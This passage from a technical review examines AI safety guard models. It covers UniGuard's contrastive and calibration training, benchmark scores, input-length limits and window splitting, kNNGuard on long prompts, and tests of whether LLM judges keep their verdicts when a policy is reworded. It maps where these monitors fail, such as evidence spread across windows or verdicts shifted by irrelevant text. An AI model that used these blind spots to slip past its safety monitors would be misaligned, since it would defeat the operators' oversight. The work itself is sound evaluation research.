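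The guard is trained on the labels as usual, but with two additional penalties. The first is a contrastive loss, which moves the vectors of two versions of a case together if their labels match and apart if their labels differ. The second compares the guard's confidence in its verdict on one version with the average probability it gives the correct label on the others. If the guard is 95% confident about one version of an agent record but gives the correct label an average probability of only 60% on the others, it is penalized for overconfidence. Underconfidence is penalized half as much.

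They tested the guard on three benchmarks with unfamiliar formats or operator-written policies. The table gives F1 and the average calibration error, which measures the gap between confidence and accuracy:

| Training | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench | Average F1 | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original guard | 9.8 | 4.3 | 56.7 | 23.6 | 43.4 |
| Labels only | 46.7 | 55.0 | 65.5 | 55.7 | 32.8 |
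| Labels and contrastive loss | 66.0 | 66.8 | 74.8 | 69.2 | 30.0 |
| Full UniGuard | 66.4 | 64.8 | 74.9 | 68.7 | 7.9 |

The full method raised average F1 by 45.1 points and lowered calibration error by 35.4. Ordinary training on the new examples accounted for about 32 points of the F1 gain, and the additional penalties accounted for the other 13. Average F1 on eight older tests of prompts and responses fell by 0.35 points.

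These scores don't directly measure consistency, since Pham and colleagues report no flip rates. None of the five formats adds irrelevant documents to a query, so UniGuard might still have the problem that She and colleagues found. A developer could add training examples that surround the same case with random passages and keep its label. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) gives some reason to expect this to work, since training guards to score paraphrases consistently made them change their labels less often without reducing accuracy on standard safety tests.

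### Short windows and split inputs

A guard that can read only a short input has the opposite problem, because it may never read two relevant texts together. The documentation for Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* gives a limit of 512 tokens and recommends splitting longer prompts into segments and scanning them in parallel. Five passages of 1,000 characters come to roughly 1,250 tokens, so even the shortest inputs in the RAG experiment would need three segments. Stated limits vary widely:

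| Model | Input limit (tokens) |
|---|---|
| MiniLM, a sentence encoder used in the guard kNNGuard | 256 |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 512 |
| Laya, 322 million parameters | 1,024 |
| CLM-8B | 8,192 |
| UniGuard | 16,000 (during training) |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, a possible replacement for MiniLM | 32,768 |

A guard that accepts long inputs may not use the whole input well. In Chen and colleagues' tests, gpt-oss-safeguard caught 84% of harmful texts in the shortest inputs and 69% in the longest, while Llama Guard 4's rate fell from 56% to 7%.

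A guard that splits the input into windows and flags it if any window looks unsafe is again scoring parts separately, so it can miss evidence spread over several windows.

Splitting an input into windows works well when one window contains all the evidence. Chen and colleagues split their longest inputs into 256-word windows, which raised the average F1 of six guards from 40% to 78%. But false alarms accumulate across windows. Each of these inputs has 128 windows, so if a guard wrongly flags 1% of harmless windows independently, it will flag 1 − 0.99¹²⁸, or 72%, of harmless inputs. The test understates this problem because Chen and colleagues had removed every filler passage that at least one guard in a set had flagged.

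*Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (Ronchetti, 2026) tested kNNGuard on a single-text task, detecting harmful content, and a relational one, judging whether a passage supports an answer. KNNGuard classifies an input by comparing its vectors with those of 100 labelled examples. Some of these vectors come from inside a language model, and Ronchetti read them at every 256th token and averaged the two highest risk scores. On inputs of more than 1,000 tokens, this raised the AUROC for detecting harmful content from 0.72 to 0.83. On the relational task, it lowered the AUROC from 0.61 to 0.56. This drop could be due to chance, but the method clearly didn't help. The answer came after the passage, so the model had not yet processed the answer at the earlier readings.

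If one of the texts is short, an operator can repeat it in every window, for example by including a short policy with each part of a long document. The guard could then relate the policy to each part, but it still couldn't relate two parts to each other.

### Two properties of a relational guard

A relational guard's verdict should change when a relevant text changes in a way that matters, and stay the same when only irrelevant text changes. A test of either property alone is easy to pass, because a guard that calls everything safe never changes its verdict over an irrelevant document, and one that responds to every edit will often change its verdict when the policy changes.

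Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, tested both properties in language models that judge an agent's actions against a written policy. They made the policy more lenient, which should turn some "unsafe" verdicts into "safe" ones. They also reworded it without changing its meaning, which three annotators confirmed. For the rewording, they subtracted the rate at which verdicts changed when the same model judged the same input again:

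| Judge | Changed under a more lenient policy | Changed by equivalent wording, above rerun rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 61.5% | 1.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.0% | 3.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.5% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35.0% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59.0% | −0.8% |

All but one of the verdict changes under the lenient policy went from "unsafe" to "safe". The table shows that the judges respond much more strongly to meaningful changes than to meaningless ones, although Weng and colleagues conclude that they respond about equally to both. The response to meaningless changes still matters, because when equivalent wording changes a verdict, at least one of the two verdicts is wrong.

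Adding irrelevant details to the policy, such as version numbers and audit dates, changed 2.5–10.5% of verdicts, mostly from "safe" to "unsafe". Some of this is noise, since GPT-5.4-mini, which had the highest rate, also changed 6.8% of its verdicts when it judged the same inputs again. Wikipedia passages shifted input guards' verdicts in the opposite direction, so raising or lowering the threshold wouldn't correct both errors.

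A crossed test can measure both properties if it also varies the irrelevant text. In the tutor and pharmacy example, a tester could add random passages to each of the four pairs or reorder the rules in each system prompt (reordering is known to affect some guards). A guard would pass only if it got all four verdicts right both before and after the change.
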